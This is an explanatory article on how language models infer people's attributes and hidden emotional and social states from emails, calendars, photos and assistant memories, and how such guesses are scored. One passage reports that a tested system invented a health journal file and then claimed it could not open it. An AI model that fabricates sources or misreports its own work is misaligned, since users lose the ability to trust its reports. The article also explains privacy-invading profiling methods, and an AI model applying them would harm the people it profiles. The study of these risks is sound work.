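# Inferring people's hidden emotional and social states from everyday digital traces with language models

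## What counts as a hidden state, and what everyday traces contain

A language model is a computer program trained on very large collections of text to interpret and produce language, and many current ones also take in images. Given a person's emails, chats, calendar and photos, such a model can describe where she works, about how old she is, whether she is under stress, and whether she has anyone to turn to. People tried to do this long before language models existed. *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, a systematic review, points to computer forensics, where investigators check whether an online account belongs to the person it appears to, and to marketing, where advertisers look for a particular kind of customer.

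Models infer hidden states from digital traces, which are records of ordinary activity such as emails, chats, calendar entries, photos, voice recordings and phone logs. People don't write calendar entries to document their moods. Traces are attractive as evidence because people mostly don't tailor them to an observer, but this also means that any sign of a mood is unintentional, and there may be none.

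### Facts, attributes and states

The surface content of a trace is what it contains before anyone interprets it, such as the words of an email or the time stamp on a message. An explicit fact about a person is one that appears in the surface content, such as an employer's name in an email signature, so a reader can check it against the trace.

A stable attribute is a lasting property such as age, occupation or religion. Sometimes a trace states it outright, but a reader often has to infer it, which language models do well. In an example from *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), a forum user complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". The comment names no city, but OpenAI's GPT-4 placed the user in Melbourne, where drivers make hook turns. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond PII* that most privacy tools look for explicit identifiers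 such as names and phone numbers. Such a tool would find nothing to remove from the hook-turn complaint.

A latent state is a changing condition that no trace contains directly, such as stress, mood, loneliness or feeling supported. It differs from a stable attribute partly in how people can check a guess about it. An address would settle whether someone lives in Melbourne. To check a guess about their stress on a Tuesday afternoon, researchers usually rely on self-report, the person's own answer on a questionnaire, which has its own errors. When researchers score a model's guesses against such answers, they use them as the ground truth.

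Personality fits neither box neatly. It lasts, like an attribute, but nobody can look it up, and *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) still describes the task of predicting it from text as unresolved. It also shades into passing states. Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, illustrate this with two emails from one student. In one he panics over an assignment and apologises for bothering the professor; in the other he is excited about two ideas and wants to talk them through. His personality is the same in both. Their model of the situation, which they take from a branch of psychology called Latent State-Trait theory, is a sum:

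observed profile = trait + state + measurement error

One study took three posts from each of 1,667 Reddit users who had written in several communities, and had a language model fill in psychological questionnaires as if it were the author of each post. Stable differences between users accounted for roughly 26% of the variation in the scores, and differences between posts by the same user accounted for the other 74%.

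The 74% includes measurement error as well as states, and the error may be large. Harry and colleagues extracted features from every post by two methods. The resulting scores hardly agreed on individual psychological dimensions (an average correlation of .06), although the overall shape of a post's profile agreed much better (.71). It is therefore safer to treat 74% as an upper limit on the share due to states. Even a much lower figure would be a reason not to describe a person from one message.

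Latent states divide further into emotional and social ones. Stress and mood are emotional states, which concern how a person feels and can change within hours. Loneliness and feeling supported are social states, which concern how a person experiences their relationships with others. Social states are easy to confuse with things that can be counted, such as a person's contacts. *Social isolation in mental health*, a conceptual review, defines loneliness as a painful gap between the social contact people want and the contact they have, and treats it as entirely subjective. *Examining social isolation and loneliness in combination in relation to social support* points out that someone with a large social network can therefore be lonely, while someone with hardly any contacts may not be.

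Support also has two sides. Received support is what others did, such as giving a lift to the hospital or sending a kind message. Perceived support is what a person believes would be available if she needed it. According to another review, *Associations between loneliness and perceived social support and outcomes of mental health*, loneliness correlates only moderately with the size of someone's network or with the support others gave. An archive of messages documents received support fairly well. In *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026) give the example of a single supportive message, which shows that someone offered support but not whether the recipient felt supported.

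The nature of a relationship is partly hidden. It may be an explicit fact that two people are sisters or colleagues, but whether they are close depends on how each of them sees it, and they may disagree.

Inferring a hidden state from traces requires a proxy, an observable sign that stands in for the state. Late-night messaging is a common proxy for poor sleep, but it shows only that someone was using a phone at night.

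### One week of traces

Phones often hold more surface content than their owners remember. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) built a test system that reads calendars, contacts, photos and location. They noticed that people often use the "organisation" field of a contact to note how they know someone, so an entry may consist of a first name, a surname and the name of a dating app. One calendar in their study contained an appointment with a person's name and the word "ultrasound". A model can easily make sensitive guesses from entries like these.

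Most material is duller than that. Take an invented employee, Marta, who coordinates deliveries for a logistics firm, and one week of her traces.

| Trace | Surface content | What it may suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, email to her manager | Two short sentences: the report will come on Thursday. No greeting. | Irritation, haste, strain |
| Tuesday, calendar | A one-to-one meeting with the manager has moved to Friday. | Overload, avoidance |
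| Wednesday, group chat | Marta posts four jokes and a row of party emoji for a colleague's birthday. | Good mood, belonging |
| Thursday, 2:07 a.m., message to a friend | "Are you awake?" | Poor sleep, worry, a need for company |
| Friday, voice note to her sister | Forty seconds about train times, in rapid speech. | Agitation, or excitement |
| Saturday, photo | Four people at a restaurant table, Marta at the end, smiling. | Friendship, enjoyment |

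The middle column contains explicit facts: Marta has a manager, a report due on Thursday and a sister. Her email signature names her employer, and a sign in the photo might show the town. A model could also infer stable attributes with some confidence, such as her line of work, but none of this information depends on how she feels.

Now suppose she is stressed and lonely. The report is late, so she answers curtly and puts off the meeting. She jokes in the chat because silence would draw questions. She lies awake, writes to a friend she has half lost touch with, and talks fast to her sister because she is anxious. At dinner the other three talk among themselves until someone holds up a phone.

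Or suppose she is relaxed and feels well looked after. She writes two-line emails to everyone. Her manager asked to move the meeting because of a dentist's appointment. She found the birthday chat funny. At 2 a.m. she was on her way home from a concert and wrote to a friend who works nights. On Friday she spoke quickly because her train was pulling in. The people at the table are her oldest friends.

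These two accounts contradict each other, yet both fit the same six items. A mixture of the two also fits. In it, Marta is badly stressed about the report, can't sleep, and writes at 2 a.m. to someone she knows won't mind being woken. Her emotional state is poor but her social state is good, so a single verdict on how she "is doing" would hide that difference.

Marta's six weak signs are still weak evidence of stress when taken together. They would be strong evidence if the alternative explanations were far-fetched, or if each sign were much more common among stressed people than among others. As it is, a reader can build a plausible story in which she is stressed or one in which she isn't, and the plausibility of either story doesn't show which is true. A model should therefore decline to guess whether she is stressed, which researchers call abstention.

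### From word counts to language models

The first computational attempts to infer what people are like from their traces relied on counting words. *Personality prediction from task-oriented and open-domain human–machine dialogues* describes an early landmark, a collection of 2,468 anonymous essays labelled with their writers' scores on the Big Five, the five broad dimensions that most personality research uses (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The psychologist James Pennebaker and colleagues labelled the essays, then looked for links between the scores and the writers' linguistic style. Later researchers paid particular attention to function words such as "the", "and" and "I". Others used Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, a hand-built dictionary that sorts words into categories. The survey *Privacy in targeted advertising on mobile devices* describes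 one team that used features of this kind to infer the age and gender of bloggers from 71,000 blogs.

Social media then offered traces from far more people. In the best-known study of that period, *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013), Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel collected the Facebook Likes of 58,466 American volunteers, about 170 per person, along with profile data and test results. They arranged the Likes in a table of users and pages, condensed it to at most 100 numerical components per user, and fitted a separate regression for each characteristic they wanted to predict.

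The method could often infer stable attributes from Likes. Given one gay and one heterosexual man, it told them apart in 88% of cases, and it did the same for a Democrat and a Republican in 85%. These percentages are for pairs, so they do not mean that the method would correctly label 88 of 100 individual men. Few of the informative Likes were obviously related to the attribute they predicted. Fewer than 5% of the users whom the researchers labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay page, and liking curly fries was among the best predictors of high intelligence.

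Likes predicted psychological measures less accurately than age. The correlation between predicted and measured values, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none, was .75 for age, .43 for openness and only .17 for satisfaction with life. Kosinski and colleagues suggested that answers to a life satisfaction questionnaire reflect the mood of the day, while Likes accumulate over a long period and may reflect only long-term happiness. They suspected that relationship status was harder to predict for a similar reason, since it also changes over time.

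The personality figures changed little in later work. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis of social-media studies that found correlations between .29 and .40 for the five traits. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, and *Toward Psychoinformatics* notes that even .40 amounts to only 16%. It adds that researchers had found correlations of similar size between smartphone call records and personality. By then, other researchers were already using phones to sense behaviour and stress.

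All these methods needed training data for every target. Kosinski and colleagues predicted political views with a formula built from 9,752 users whose views they already knew, and that formula could not predict anything else. Language models removed that requirement. Staab and colleagues gave nine models, none of them trained for the task, the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked in a single prompt for eight attributes: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of the labels, from 97.8% for sex to 62.5% for income, and it cost about a hundredth of what human labellers would.

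The authors produced those labels themselves by reading the profiles and keeping only the answers they felt at least "quite certain" about. The 85.5% therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers on attributes those readers could infer from a profile. That is a reasonable standard for a home town, but it would be a poor one for loneliness, since a human reader of Marta's week is in no better position than the model to tell whether she is lonely.

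The kind of data that can be used has also changed. Online advertisers built their profiles (stored facts and inferences about a person, used to decide how to treat them) from structured data: purchases, visited web addresses and coordinates. Radway and colleagues argue that photos, inboxes and calendars can now be used in the same way, because a model can read them as they are. They tested this with off-the-shelf models by showing 465 volunteers five inferences each about themselves. The volunteers rated 48.8% of the inferences as accurate and another 16.7% as somewhat accurate, even though the system looked at only ten photos per phone. Location and finances were the main topics, and only 2.6% of the inferences concerned mental health, so the accuracy ratings mostly apply to facts and attributes.

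Developers who do without training data can easily miss that they have also lost their test data. Building a predictor used to take thousands of verified answers, and some of those could be used to test it. Anyone can ask a language model whether Marta is lonely without having seen a single confirmed case, and the reply will be fluent whether or not it is correct.

### Two ways to score a guess

Where verified answers do exist, there are two quite different things to measure. Score closeness is how near the predicted scores lie to the reported ones on average. A common formula, which both Ding and colleagues and Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2026), in *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*, use in some version, is

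closeness = 1 − (mean absolute error ÷ range of the scale)

Differentiation is whether the predictions correctly distinguish between people, or between moments for the same person. Suppose five people rate their stress on a scale from 1 to 5 as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a model predicts 3 for everyone. Its errors are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, which average 1.2. The range of the scale is 4, so closeness is 1 − 1.2/4, or 70%. The model gets this seemingly good score without distinguishing between any of the five people.

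The problem shows up in two other measures, correlation and the spread ratio. Correlation measures whether people who report higher scores also receive higher predictions. For each person, we subtract the average reported score from their reported score and the average prediction from their prediction, then multiply the two differences. Correlation is the average of these products across all the people, divided by the standard deviations of both the reported and predicted scores. A standard deviation measures how widely scores vary. Correlation ranges from −1, a perfectly reversed pattern, to 1. The spread ratio is the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the reported scores. A ratio of 1 means the predictions vary as much as the reported scores, and a ratio near 0 means the model gives almost everyone the same score.

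| Model | Predictions for people reporting 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Closeness | Correlation | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 70% | none (no variation) | 0 |
| Too low, right order | 1, 1.25, 1.5, 1.75, 2 | 62.5% | 1 | 0.25 |
| Backwards | 3.5, 3.25, 3, 2.75, 2.5 | 62.5% | −1 | 0.25 |

The constant model's predictions are closest to the true scores. The model with the right order and the backwards model tie on closeness, although an employer or a doctor looking for the most stressed person would find her with the first and pick the least stressed person with the second. Closeness alone is therefore not enough to judge a model. Correlation alone is not enough either, because the model with the right order would rate the stress of the most stressed person in the group as a mild 2.

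Ding and colleagues found the same pattern when they had ten language models predict the questionnaire answers of 80 adolescents from their private Instagram messages. For the tendency to compare oneself with others, closeness was 83.3%, the correlation was −.14 and the spread ratio was .45. For how often the adolescents communicated online about mental-health problems, closeness was 82.0%, but the correlation was .38 and the spread ratio was .92. Anyone who saw only the closeness figures would think the models equally good at predicting both. Communication about mental health takes place in the messages themselves, whereas adolescents can compare themselves with others without writing anything about it.

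A closeness figure also means little without a baseline. Peng and colleagues built "digital twins", language models that received one person's answers to more than 500 questions and then predicted that person's answers to new ones. Their closeness averaged .748, compared with .629 for random answers and .734 for the same model with no personal information. Adding the person's answers therefore improved closeness by only .014. The average correlation across people was about .20. These were survey answers on topics such as politics and shopping, and stress may behave differently, but a model can score high closeness without personal information on any scale where most people are near the middle.

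A model can also tell people apart without detecting any latent state. If logistics coordinators report more stress than librarians, a model that recognises people's jobs from their email signatures will produce estimates that correlate somewhat with stress across people, from job alone. Testing whether it detects Marta's stress requires comparing her with herself at different times. Researchers do this with experience sampling, in which they ask people several times during an ordinary day how they feel at that moment, then correlate the model's estimates with each person's answers separately. A model that assigned Marta her usual stress level every day could score high on closeness for a month and still miss the one day she was close to quitting.

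## How a model turns personal files into facts about their owner

On Marta's devices, the six items from her week would be among thousands of others, in a mailbox, a calendar database, an audio folder and a camera roll. A program that profiles her has to convert these files into a form a language model can process, find the ones relevant to a question, condense them, produce a guess and store it. Every step loses information, and a later step usually can't recover what an earlier one dropped.

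### From file to stored claim

Emails, chats and calendar entries are already text. Photos can go straight into a model that accepts images, or a program can first replace them with descriptions. *PAL-Bench* (Yan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 50 synthetic photo albums with known answers, uses descriptions. For each photo, software writes a caption, reads any visible text and detects faces, giving the same label to faces that seem to belong to one person. The systems being tested receive only this output, along with the time and rough location. If the software can't read a name badge, no later step can use the name. Marta's restaurant photo might become "four people at a table, smiling", which doesn't show whether anyone was talking to her. A plain transcript of her voice note would include the train times but not how fast she spoke.

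A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the complete Reddit histories of 208 users, one user at a time, and seven histories did not fit. A program can get around the limit through retrieval, which means searching the archive for the passages most relevant to a question and giving the model only those. It can also have a model read everything once, piece by piece, and write notes.

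In GraphProfiler, a model reads a user's posts one by one and records the people, places, jobs and habits in them, and the relations between them. These records form a network of short notes, each linked to the post it came from. GraphProfiler answers later questions from the network instead of the posts. Assistants that remember their users keep similar notes. *QUMem* (2026) describes one such system, Mem0, which extracts information about the user from conversations and adds, updates or deletes entries as new conversations arrive.

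Notes save space, but they can replace a trace with an interpretation. Marta's "Are you awake?" might be recorded as "messages a friend at 2 a.m.", which is still surface content, or as "sleeps badly", which is an inference. A model that later reads only "sleeps badly" can't tell that the evidence was a single message. GraphProfiler links its notes to the posts behind them, so anyone who doubts a note can check the evidence.

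To make a guess, the model takes a question and the selected passages or notes and returns an answer, often with an explanation and a confidence level. GraphProfiler prompts the model for one attribute at a time and has it cite the notes it used. The program then stores the answer in a profile, where it can remain after the files are gone and serve as evidence for further guesses.

### Finding passages by words and by meaning

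The older way to search an archive is to look for passages that contain the words of the question, giving more weight to rare words than to common ones. This works well for names and invoice numbers but fails when the passage and the question express the same thing in different words.

Retrieval by meaning relies on a second model, which turns every passage into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Its developers train it so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The program turns the question into a list as well and compares it with each passage, usually by this formula:

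similarity = (q · p) ÷ (|q| × |p|)

Here q and p are the lists of numbers for the question and the passage. The program multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the products. It then treats each list as an arrow in space and divides the sum by the product of the arrows' lengths. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Many systems run both searches and merge the results. The two kinds of score are on different scales, so adding them would make little sense. A common solution, reciprocal rank fusion, ignores the scores and uses only each passage's position in the two rankings:

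merged score = 1 ÷ (60 + rank by words) + 1 ÷ (60 + rank by meaning)

A passage that is missing from one ranking gets nothing for it. The constant 60 is a convention that keeps a single first place from deciding the outcome. Suppose someone asks of Marta's archive, "Has Marta been sleeping badly?", and the two searches rank four invented passages like this:

| Passage | Rank by words | Rank by meaning | Merged score |
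|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague in the group chat: "My son has been sleeping badly." | 1 | 1 | 0.0328 |
| Booking for a sleeping compartment on a night train | 2 | 4 | 0.0318 |
| Marta to a friend, 2:07 a.m.: "Are you awake?" | none | 2 | 0.0161 |
| Calendar: "Mattress delivery" | none | 3 | 0.0159 |

Retrieval by meaning finds Marta's message even though it shares no word with the question. Merging the two rankings then moves the message down, because the train booking appears in both. If the program passes on only the top two passages, the model will have to draw conclusions about Marta's sleep from passages about a colleague's child and a train booking. Neither search checks whose sleep a passage is about. Some systems add a third search to make up for such gaps. Zep, another memory system that *QUMem* describes, also follows links in a network of facts that records when each fact was valid.

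Archives of real files produce similar mistakes. For *HippoCamp*, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026) collected files from people's computers, anonymised them and combined them into the archives of three fictional people: a student, a lawyer and a financial analyst. The archives hold more than 2,000 files, and 581 questions test what a system can find out from them. One question was "Based on my records, what do I usually do each week for my health?" The information needed to answer it was in calendar entries, running logs, photos, voice memos, notes and emails.

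A standard retrieval system fetched a Walmart annual report, probably because company reports also mention health, and concluded that the archive held no evidence. A second system had relevant files available but fell back on general health advice. A third, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, made up a health journal file and then reported that it couldn't open it. The best system overall, ChatGPT's agent mode, found genuine health records but described the routine of the user's pet.

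The last two mistakes are more worrying for profiling because they are harder to recognize than an empty or generic answer. A fluent account of a weekly routine, with a file name attached, looks like a finding even when it is wrong. None of the systems checked its final answer against the files before giving it.

### Facts that appear only when files are combined

A model can infer much of a profile only by combining files. Yan and colleagues give an example from one of their synthetic albums. In March, a screenshot of a restaurant reservation shows the name Darius Campbell but no face. In May, the owner has dinner with a man whom no caption names. The same face appears at weekends and family occasions for months, and in October it is in a photo with a birthday card that reads "Happy Birthday Darius". From these images, a system can conclude that the man is Darius Campbell and probably the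 owner's partner.

As a check on whether real albums work this way, ten volunteers each listed twelve facts about themselves that their own photos revealed, without handing over the photos. Of the 120 facts, 101 depended on several photos, with a median of four per fact. Ten people are too few to show how common this is. The synthetic albums also make the task easier in one respect, because 82.4% of their photos contain readable text, compared with a median of 17% in the volunteers' albums. Even so, the best system matched fewer than one in five of the hardest-to-identify people to the right face.

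GraphProfiler's citations give a measure of how sparse such evidence is. The Reddit users in its test had written an average of about 450 comments. The system typically cited 2.6% of a user's posts when inferring age and 3.1% when inferring sex, which would be about a dozen posts for an average user. When Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the cited posts, it got 51.9% of the attributes right, compared with 7.5% when given the same number of random posts by the same person. GraphProfiler got 84.6% using its network of notes on the whole history.

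A small set of posts therefore carries much of the signal, but far from all of it. The model cited these posts as its evidence, but posts it didn't cite may contain the same information. Deleting a dozen revealing comments makes the inference harder but not impossible. The notes record where each guess came from, but they did not make the guesses more accurate. On a synthetic test with eight attributes, GraphProfiler reached 86.7%, while simply giving the model all the posts reached 88.7%.

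These are stable attributes. One case in HippoCamp comes closer to a latent state because it concerns how one of its fictional people copes with stress from exams and work. The expected answer is that this person runs every morning except Wednesday. A training plan and a confirmation email show preparation for a half-marathon, and running logs show the regular runs. Chat messages show that the person skips Wednesdays to do legal-aid work. A photo shows running clothes laid out the night before.

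The system has to combine several kinds of file to find the person's running routine, but the person has already recorded how they feel. Diary entries describe more tension on days without a run, and a voice memo connects missed exercise with stress. Without the diary and the memo, the files would only suggest someone who likes running or is training for a race. A model that still answered "running relieves their stress" would be relying on what is true of many runners.

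Yang and colleagues separate questions about facts in the files from questions that require understanding the person, such as their preferences, habits and ways of working. ChatGPT's agent mode answered 62.8% of the factual questions correctly and 48.3% of the profiling questions. There were few profiling questions, apparently about twenty per person, so a difference of a few points would mean little. Scores differed much more between the three archives. On factual questions, the same system scored 90.3% with the lawyer's files, which are mostly formal documents, and 31.2% with the student's, which are full of photos, videos and other people. Any evidence about Marta's friendships in her archive would be in material like the student's.

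### What PRIVA-SEE got right on 465 phones

HippoCamp's people are fictional, but PRIVA-SEE, a system that Radway and colleagues tested on 465 volunteers, carried out the whole sequence with data from real phones. The volunteers were American adults from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The app read their contacts, calendar, current location and ten photos, as well as reminders on iPhones. Llama 3.2, a model from Meta, analyzed the photos, and a related text model, Llama 3.3, analyzed everything else. Both drafted guesses on sensitive topics and gave reasons for them. The system then picked the five guesses about each person that seemed most likely to be sensitive, specific and accurate. The process took less than three minutes on average, and the researchers deleted the phone data afterwards.

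The volunteers rated 48.8% of the guesses accurate, 16.7% somewhat accurate, 3.6% neither accurate nor inaccurate, 13.1% somewhat inaccurate and 17.8% extremely inaccurate. Some of the accurate guesses were very specific, such as a car insurance policy number that the model read from a photo of the card. Others were sensitive. For example, the model inferred one person's diagnosis of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and the treatment, from a calendar entry celebrating two months on Concerta, a drug for the disorder.

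The model's guesses were most accurate when its explanations cited telephone area codes (62.3%), followed by calendar entries and reminders (59.3%), contacts (53.9%) and screenshots (52.9%). Location was cited most often, in 36.3% of explanations, but isn't among these four. These percentages depend on the model's explanations, which may not match how it arrived at its guesses.

The volunteers also explained what was wrong with inaccurate guesses and with the reasons given for them. Some named more than one problem.

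| Problem | Share of errors | A volunteer's comment |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong income or financial situation | 33.3% | "I'd say my income is more middle class." |
| Right fact, wrong time | 18.7% | "[I] was involved but no longer am." |
| Right fact, wrong person | 11.9% | "My husband has a moderately high income. I do not." |
| Reasoning from a false fact | 10.3% | "The address is in the city, not suburbs." |
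| Wrong age, sex or other demographic trait | 8.6% | "I am 22, so I am slightly below the described age bracket." |
| Feeling overstated | 6.4% | "I would not say it was a strong connection, just a connection." |
| Relationship overstated | 3.5% | "I don't have a close relationship with them." |

Most income errors occurred because the model inferred a prosperous resident from a prosperous neighbourhood. The sample probably made this error more frequent, because 28.7% of the volunteers earned less than $25,000 a year, compared with 8.2% of Americans by the paper's figures. The last two rows are small, but only they concern hidden states. In these cases, a contact entry proved that two people knew each other, and the model also guessed how much they mattered to each other.

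Many guesses extended to people other than the phone's owner. About a quarter (23.9%) took the form "you or someone close to you", and 9.6% concerned family or relationships. The model inferred a pregnancy from the "ultrasound" appointment, but the volunteer explained that the pregnant person was a sister-in-law, who had not installed any app. In another case, the model concluded from a photo of a person standing next to a horse that the volunteer had a personal connection to a horse, but the person was the volunteer's daughter. Radway and colleagues point out that an advertiser could still use such a mistake, since the parent may well pay for the riding lessons.

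### How much the 48.8% can bear

The main result, that half of the guesses were right, covers only the guesses PRIVA-SEE chose to show, and likely accuracy was one of its criteria for choosing them. If a phone held strong evidence about someone's religion and none about their health, the system could show a guess about religion and leave out health. Its accuracy on everything it drafted may have been much lower. The study also can't show how many of the facts on a phone the system missed.

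This weakens the paper's comparison with data brokers, the companies that collect and sell personal data. In an earlier study that the paper cites, major brokers averaged 24.4% accuracy on age and gender. But those brokers had to get two particular attributes right, whereas PRIVA-SEE could choose which attributes to infer.

Some of the statements were also hard to disagree with, such as those about "you or someone close to you", which covers many people. Suppose one person in ten has a certain medical condition, cases occur at random, and everyone has ten people close to them. The chance that at least one of these eleven people has it is 1 − 0.9¹¹, or 69%. A program that made this claim about everyone, without seeing their phones, would therefore be right for about two-thirds of people. Flattering statements are even harder to disagree with. From a series of therapy appointments, the model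 concluded that one volunteer prioritised their "mental health and well-being". The volunteer rated this as accurate, but the calendar showed only that they had appointments, and few people would deny such a description of themselves.

The study did not test how many guesses volunteers would accept if the system had made them about somebody else. Without that simple control, nobody can say how much of the 48.8% came from the phones and how much from statements that fit most people. The insurance number obviously came from a phone, but "a homeowner with a moderate to high income level" may fit many of the volunteers.

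Other features of the study lower the figure. Meta released both Llama models in late 2024, and current models read images and long documents far better. The system also saw only ten photos and had only three minutes. Radway and colleagues therefore describe their accuracies as lower bounds on what a company could achieve. That is plausible for facts that a phone contains, because a better model will misread fewer acronyms and addresses. It is less plausible for the largest group of errors, because no model can tell what one resident earns from the average income of a street. A better model would be more accurate in such cases mainly by declining to guess.

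Seeing the guesses made the volunteers more cautious. Before and after using the app, they rated how comfortable they would be giving a social media company access to each kind of data. The estimated odds of a more comfortable answer fell by about two thirds for photos, a little over half for calendars and location, and two fifths for contacts, which people had been reluctant to share from the start. 52% said they would change how they grant permissions, and 28% said they wouldn't. Thirteen people said they had become more willing to share.

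The drop was largest among people who found the guesses uncomfortable. Radway and colleagues write that accuracy made it larger too, but for photos, calendars and location their estimates of that effect are too imprecise to distinguish it from zero. Volunteers felt comfortable with 66% of the accurate guesses and only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones, and some objected to what might follow from a false claim about them. They reported all of this at the end of a study about privacy, when they may have sensed which answer the researchers hoped for. The researchers use these responses to argue for clearer permission requests, but they did not check whether anyone later changed a setting.

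### From single facts to a person's current situation

A fairer test fixes the questions in advance, so that a system isn't judged only on what it does well. *P-ContextBench* (Brown, Bari and colleagues, 2026) does this with 100 fictional Americans. A language model answered a life-story interview of more than 100 questions for each person, and the researchers distilled the answers into about 100 hidden facts per person. A model then wrote messages and calendar entries that hint at these facts without stating them. For example, they mention pharmacy visits and insurance payments instead of naming a disease. At least two entries support each fact, and if a second model couldn't recover the fact from them, the researchers discarded them. They then mixed in two and a half times as much irrelevant material.

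The 4,810 questions come in five levels. At the first and easiest level, a model has to recover one fact from either the messages or the calendar. At the second, it has to combine the two sources. At the third, it has to notice that something has changed and describe how things stand now. At the fourth, it has to identify patterns, such as a person's motives, values or ways of coping. At the fifth, the fictional person asks for something, and the model has to decide whether to agree to it. For example, one person feels fine and wonders about skipping "the little pill" for a few days. A good answer would advise against it and suggest asking the doctor.

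Each model received a person's entire log, so retrieval errors play no part in the scores. They are averages over three runs, in per cent:

| Model | One source | Two sources | Current state | Pattern | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.8 | 86.0 | 72.9 | 74.5 | 64.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.1 | 74.7 | 50.7 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5 | 72.7 | 50.0 | 59.3 | 50.8 |
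| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.0 | 66.2 | 49.1 | 54.8 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 75.9 | 58.0 | 39.2 | 47.5 | 35.7 |

Every model scores more than 20 points lower on current states than on single facts. Four of the five are small, cheap models, and the strongest, Sonnet 4.6, is no longer among the best available, so the absolute scores will soon be out of date. The order of difficulty may last longer, since Sonnet shows the same drop despite its higher scores.

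Of the model's imperfect answers about a current state, 81% left out at least one fact that the answer key required. Only 10% described the current state wrongly or gave an outdated version of it. One sample question concerns a household that had thought about moving to an apartment and now plans to stay in its house, with a rail and grab bars. The model got all of this right but lost credit because it didn't mention two of the circumstances behind the decision.

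Partial credit of this kind also explains why Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 50.0% on current states but earned full credit in all three runs on only 5.1% of those questions. Brown and colleagues interpret such gaps as unreliability, and some of the gap surely is. But if every answer had been either right or wrong and the runs were independent, a model averaging 50% would get at least 12.5% of questions right in all three runs. A figure of 5.1% is possible only if many of Haiku's answers were partly right, and giving incomplete answers is a different problem from being right in one run and wrong in the next.

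Longer answer keys also account for some of the drop. An easy question requires one fact, while a question about patterns often requires three or more. A model that finds each fact 90% of the time will find all three only 73% of the time, even if it has no particular difficulty with patterns. But longer answer keys can't explain the roughly 29% of imperfect answers about patterns in which the model mentioned relevant evidence and failed to draw the required conclusion from it.

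A profile can mislead by leaving facts out as well as by inventing them. Suppose a model says that Marta is under pressure because of a late report but omits that she has a friend she can wake at night. Everything it says is true, yet a reader would get the wrong idea of how she is doing. Such errors are hard to catch because checking each statement against the files turns up nothing false.

Irrelevant material had little effect on accuracy in P-ContextBench. Raising the amount of filler from one to two and a half times the evidence changed average accuracy on the three harder levels from 51.2% to 50.5%. In a separate comparison, adding decoys, which are conversations that resemble evidence but concern someone else, changed accuracy from 50.0% to 49.7%. Neither change was statistically significant. These results may not hold for real archives, because P-ContextBench checked that each decoy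 clearly belonged to another person, and real archives come with no such guarantee. In HippoCamp, the best system confused a user with a pet.

In P-ContextBench, "current state" covers things like a housing plan, which has a definite answer that the logs support. The benchmark includes only facts that a model could recover, so it contains nothing like Marta's week, where the evidence fits two opposite stories. Questions about motives and coping come closer to latent states, but the correct answer is whatever a language model wrote about a fictional person. Nobody can check that answer with the person, as Ding and colleagues could with the adolescents whose Instagram messages they studied. Scores of 50 to 75% on this benchmark therefore don't show how well the same models would recognise stress or loneliness.

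### What an assistant's memory gives away

All these systems set out to profile someone, but an assistant that keeps a memory of its user builds a profile as a by-product of helping with letters and travel plans. *MemAudit* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such a memory contains. The researchers gave each of 50 simulated users 31 hidden properties: skills, areas of knowledge, past experiences, personality traits and preferences about how they like to be helped. The assistant never saw this list. It helped each user with 31 ordinary tasks, each designed to bring out one property without asking for it.

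In one case, a user asked whether to pay off a loan early. Over several messages, they repeatedly mentioned keeping their emergency fund above a fixed minimum and the danger of overlooking a fee or a day's interest. The user never described their own character, but a reader of the conversation would still learn that they put safety before a small gain.

After the last task, a separate model tried to reconstruct the 31 properties from the assistant's memory alone, once with the full memory and once with only the five entries that the memory's own search returned for each property. Another model graded each attempt from 0 to 1. The authors compared a memory that stores all conversations verbatim to systems that condense them in different ways.

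| Memory | Everything | Top five entries | Past experiences, top five | Preferences, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim record | .624 | .503 | .297 | .736 |
| A-MEM (linked notes) | .611 | .540 | .351 | .721 |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | .613 | .473 | .242 | .736 |

A fourth system, Mem-T, stored too much for its complete memory to fit into the evaluating model, and it scored .465 with five entries. All the assistants, including one with no memory, completed more than 99.8% of the tasks, so task completion could not be used to judge an assistant's memory.

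The verbatim record works best when the evaluator can read everything, and A-MEM's notes work best when it has to search, so condensing loses a little information but makes the rest easier to find. Preferences are the easiest to recover, since users tend to state outright that they want short answers or blunt feedback. Past experiences are the hardest, and Ma and colleagues suggest this is because a memory may record that something happened but not what it led to. A memory can easily keep the fact that Marta's report was late, but it loses the connection to her sleepless night unless some entry records the two together.

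These numbers may not hold for real users, because the model that simulated the users was instructed to mention past events that resembled the current task, and a real person might not bring them up. Some of the failures also have causes other than memory. Human reviewers checked 30 cases that the automatic analysis had blamed on memory and found that the user had actually disclosed the information in only 22 of them.

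The evaluator recovered noticeably more when it could see the whole memory than when it used the assistant's own search. This gap probably matters more for privacy than either score. When a user asks her assistant what it knows about her, the answer draws on a few retrieved entries, so someone who obtains a copy of the whole memory can learn things about her that the assistant never mentioned.

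## What people write in messages and what they feel

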